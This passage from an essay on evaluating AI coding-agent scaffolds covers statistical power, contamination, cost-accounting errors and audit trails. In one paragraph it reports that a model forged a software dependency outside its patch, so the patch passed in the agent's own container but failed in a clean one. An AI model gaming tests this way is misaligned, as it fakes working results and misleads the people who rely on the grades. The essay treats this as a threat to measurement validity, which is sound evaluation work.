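| Tasks | Number | Anthropic's scaffold | deepagents | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 61 | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| Contest | 19 | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |

Weighted by the number of tasks, they nearly cancel: 61/80 × (−9.0) + 19/80 × 23.7 ≈ −1.2.

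To test whether chance could explain the contrast, Arjmandi shuffled the labels "repository" and "contest" among the tasks. Few shuffles produced a contrast this large (p = 0.003). Arjmandi still treats the finding as exploratory, having chosen this split after seeing the results for each project. The original plan included a prediction that the effect might depend on the type of task, but the tasks can be divided in many ways, and one division may look striking by chance. The correction for multiple tests also changed during the revision. The corrected value was 0.10 in a family of seven tests and 0.013 in a family of four.

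The evidence for each half of the contrast is weaker than the intervals suggest. Both intervals narrowly exclude zero, but the separate tests give p-values of 0.061 for repository tasks and 0.092 for contest tasks. The GPT-5.5 results don't confirm the contrast, because the model solved every contest problem in both scaffolds and its difference on repository tasks was only +1.6 points.

Run-time leakage could also have affected the contest results. People often post solutions soon after a contest, so many were probably online when the agents ran in August. The paper states that all scaffolds ran under the same network constraints but doesn't specify them. If the agents had web access, a scaffold with better search could have found more solutions. This is conjecture, but someone with access to the logs could check it.

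### How far the weaknesses reach

The selection of tasks may have biased the comparison. The 24 tasks that one system had passed and the other had failed are 9% of the full set but 30% of the final one. According to the pass rates in *Harness or Model?*, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's scaffold had passed 17 of them and Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's scaffold had passed the other 7. The final set therefore has an excess of tasks that OpenAI's scaffold had passed and Anthropic's had failed. If the models caused those outcomes, they would get much the same outcomes in deepagents, and the comparison would still be fair. If the scaffolds caused some of them, the selection favours OpenAI's scaffold and disadvantages Anthropic's. Both measured differences are in the direction this bias would produce, though chance explains them equally well. Weighting the three groups of tasks by their shares of the full set would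 remove most of this problem.

Low statistical power is a bigger limitation of the study. The plan was to run each task three times, which Arjmandi expected would be enough to detect differences of 8 to 10 points. With two runs, the smallest detectable difference was expected to rise to about 12 points, far above most advertised gains.

The settings did not match completely either. OpenAI's scaffold had 4 GiB of memory and the others had 8, because Arjmandi had raised the limit for some of them after crashes. If OpenAI's scaffold also needed more memory, its reported score is too low. The published settings list medium reasoning effort for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's scaffold but no effort setting in deepagents, so readers can't confirm that the model ran at the same effort in both.

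The evidence that the repository tasks are clean rests on where the code came from. Arjmandi planted canaries (unique strings that a model could reproduce only if it had trained on the text) in the private material but never tested the models for them. The risk of contamination is small for code that was never public, although a vendor might still receive such code if developers use an AI assistant. About 30 repository tasks also have overly strict tests that import internal names. Arjmandi did not keep a list of these tasks, so can't check whether they favoured one scaffold.

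The August version also contained a serious error in its cost figures. Model providers charge less for cached text, which they have already processed, and Arjmandi's software counted this text twice for deepagents. A run with 1,000 input tokens, of which 950 involved the cache, was recorded as 1,950. The August version put deepagents' cost per solved task at 2.6 times that of the vendor's scaffold with Opus 4.8 and 1.8 times with GPT-5.5. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 with Opus and 1.2 with GPT-5.5. The corrected Opus figure is still uncertain because 58 runs left no usage record. The true ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on how the unrecorded spending divides between the two scaffolds. The error did not affect the grades.

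Outsiders can't rerun the comparison because publishing the tasks would expose them to future models. Arjmandi offers the tasks to reviewers under a confidentiality agreement and has released the analysis code and evaluation software. Another company could repeat the design on its own code, which would also test whether the result holds beyond one organisation's projects.

### Judging a published gain

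A reader can judge any published claim of a scaffold gain by applying the checks below in order. The early checks establish whether the gain exists, and the later ones how far it extends.

| Check | Evidence to look for | Conclusion to reject if the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same model | The same version and reasoning effort on both sides, including any secondary models | The scaffold caused the rise |
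| 2. Same conditions | The same tasks, limits, machines and scoring rule, and a working adapter for each scaffold | The scaffold's design caused the rise, and not a setting |
| 3. More than noise | Outcomes for each task, reruns, and an interval that excludes zero | The new scaffold is better |
| 4. No answers within reach | A closed network, no later commits, and an audit of both scaffolds' logs | The agent has become better at repairing bugs |
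| 5. Frozen scaffold | Separate development tasks, and the number of versions tried on the test | The gain will carry over to other tasks |
| 6. Clean tasks | The gain on post-cutoff or private tasks | The gain will carry over to unfamiliar code |
| 7. Scope and cost | The gain on several models, and the cost per solved task | The gain will carry over to other models, or is worth its price |

A missing control limits what readers can conclude from a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. A gain on SWE-bench Verified that passes the first three checks is a real gain on Verified, even if nobody has measured it on clean tasks.

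Many advertised gains are so small that the third check is the deciding one. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites Zhipu's claim of a 2.4-point gain for ZCode. If the two scaffolds have different outcomes on 13% of tasks, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size requires about 1,800 tasks with one run per scaffold. With 500 tasks, it requires about four runs per scaffold, even if nearly all the noise comes from variation between runs.

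### The checks applied to a 7.5-point gap

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a larger difference in its scaffold comparison. With Inkling, an open-weight model, OpenCode resolved 91.6% of the 642 tasks and the scaffold Pi resolved 84.1%, a gap of 7.5 points, or about 48 tasks.

Both sides used the same model, with the highest reasoning effort, a million-token context window, no turn limit and 50 minutes per attempt. Other conditions were similar but not identical. An agent that ran out of time without a passing patch got a second attempt, and the second result counted. This rule applied to every scaffold, but it helps most those that often time out.

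The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error is about 1.8 points even without matching outcomes task by task, so the gap is about four standard errors. The same study also reports a significant 1.7-point lead for OpenCode over Pi with another model, Kimi K3, but the evidence for that lead is much weaker. It was the only significant result among six comparisons on two models. If there were no real differences, six independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. Part of the lead also comes from a fault in the setup. Both scaffolds gave the agent a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. This mismatch crashed the grading of five Pi tasks and two OpenCode tasks, which were counted as failures. If all seven would otherwise have passed, the lead shrinks from 11 tasks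 to 8, or 1.2 points.

The agents could reach only the model during the test, and the repositories contained no later commits. However, the researchers graded these runs in the container the agent had used, which they did not do for their main results. In one of the main runs, Inkling had forged a software dependency outside its patch, so the patch passed in the agent's container but failed in a clean one. A few of the passes in the scaffold comparison may therefore be false, but the researchers found only a handful of such forgeries in the main runs, far fewer than 48. They are unlikely to have tuned the scaffolds to the test, since they used released versions, but the scaffolds' developers may have used the public tasks.

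The claim fails the check for clean tasks because the fixes are public and older than the models. Its scope is also limited, since the three scaffolds differed by only 0.9 points with GLM-5.3, although that model resolved about 96% of the tasks, which left little room for a difference. Cost could favour Pi, which, with Kimi K3, used half as many tokens per solved task as mini-SWE-agent. The evidence supports the claim that, with Inkling, OpenCode resolves more of these familiar tasks than Pi, but it does not show that a company using Inkling on private code would see the same gain.

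### Crossing the scaffold with exposure

Clean tasks show what a scaffold gains without memorisation, but not how much memorisation distorted the gain on a public benchmark. Arjmandi's repository and contest tasks, for example, are both clean, so comparing them can't measure the effect of memorisation. Measuring the distortion requires running both scaffolds on both exposed and clean tasks, all with the same backbone. If the two groups of tasks are otherwise alike, the difference between the gain on exposed tasks and the gain on clean ones reflects exposure.

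An older backbone can test whether they are. Suppose the exposed tasks date from 2025 and the clean ones from autumn 2026. For a model whose training data ends in 2024, any real difference between the two gains comes from the tasks themselves. The gains in this example are invented:

| | Gain on 2025 tasks | Gain on 2026 tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model, exposed to the 2025 tasks | 8 points | 3 points | 5 points |
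| Older model, exposed to neither | 5 points | 4 points | 1 point |

Exposure accounts for about 4 of the newer model's 8 points on the 2025 tasks. This estimate assumes that the change of tasks affects the scaffold gain equally for both models, which is doubtful because scaffold gains vary widely between models. The estimate also combines the errors of four gains, so with one run on 250 tasks per group, the smallest detectable effect rises from about 9 points to about 13.

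Rewritten tasks are easier to match, because each has the same bug as its original. Chen and colleagues completed half of such a design by comparing original and disguised tasks, with recent issues as a control, all in mini-SWE-agent. Running the same tasks in a second scaffold would complete it.

No published study appears to have run the full design on coding tasks. The closest is *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which tested mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode with four models on 54 tasks from Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It ran each agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. The rewrites keep the program's behaviour but change its form, for example by swapping the branches of a condition, renaming local variables or adding code that never runs.

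Their results show directly whether a rewrite changes the scaffold gain, because:

G_original − G_rewritten = (drop in the new scaffold) − (drop in the old scaffold)

The resolve rate fell significantly in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, by up to 6.7 points. Mahmud and colleagues report that mini-SWE-agent tended to lose less than OpenCode. So if OpenCode is the new scaffold, its measured gain tends to be lower on rewritten code. The order of the models by how much they were affected also differed between scaffolds. Qwen3.6-27B was among the least affected in mini-SWE-agent on Verified and the most affected in OpenCode.

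This tests robustness, though, rather than memorisation. The rewrites leave file and class names unchanged, so a model can still recognise Django. Some also add decoys, unused code containing words from the issue, which could mislead even an agent that has never seen the project. The study has no control group of unseen tasks, which would help separate the two effects.

Outside coding, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds on five models using GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The largest gap between scaffolds on one model was 28 points. The paper proposes a follow-up in which every pairing of model and scaffold also attempts GAIA's held-out questions, as a contamination-free check. That would vary scaffold and exposure independently, but with only one run per pairing, as the paper suggests, the results would be very noisy.

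### Audit trails and the cost of full controls

Readers can apply these checks only if the publisher of a score discloses enough. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what the maintainers did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. The publisher would also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

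Ganhotra would also apply the norm to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal software-engineering benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without disclosing what the tasks were or how anyone had checked them. Ganhotra also notes that OpenAI published its audit finding that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken, but not the labels for individual tasks. Without those labels, other teams can't drop the same tasks and recalculate their scaffold gains.

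For comparing scaffolds, the second score is the most useful part of the proposal. If both scaffolds had a second score, readers could calculate the gain on the cleaner tasks. But an audit of the benchmark alone would not show that one scaffold ran with a newer model or that a team reported the best of 20 runs. The trail would also need the model version, the settings, the outcome of every run on every task, and the number of scaffold versions tried. Private benchmarks can provide most of this without revealing their tasks. Arjmandi's release includes results for each run under disguised task names.

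Full controls cost less to run than they may seem to, although the main objection to them is that they are too expensive for a small team. Arjmandi's whole study used about $2,300 of model time by the corrected records, and somewhat more by the bills. The Opus 4.8 runs cost roughly $2 to $3 each. At that price, testing two scaffolds on 250 exposed and 250 clean tasks would cost $2,000 to $3,000 for one run per task with each scaffold, and $10,000 to $15,000 for five.

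Using a cheaper model would lower the cost, but the gain may not carry over to the model the team uses. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost about 0.15 yuan per attempt on the larger set of Verified tasks, so all 5,000 attempts would cost about $100.

Clean tasks are the larger expense, because people have to write or check them. Arjmandi saved labour by using one language model to write or rewrite the task descriptions and another to review them, with people checking a sample. Even so, 51 of the 179 descriptions needed corrections. Chandra, in *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, argues that because better benchmarks are expensive, a community effort is more feasible than one by a single organisation. Ganhotra's proposal would also spread the cost, since every team that uses a public benchmark could rely on the same audit.

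A small team can still use several of the controls. Fixing the model version, closing the network, freezing the scaffold and publishing the outcome of every task require few resources. With a private set of 50 tasks from its own work and five runs per scaffold, the team can detect a gain of about 6 points on those tasks if nearly all the noise comes from variation between runs. If it can't manage even that, it can limit its claim to the model and public tasks that it tested.
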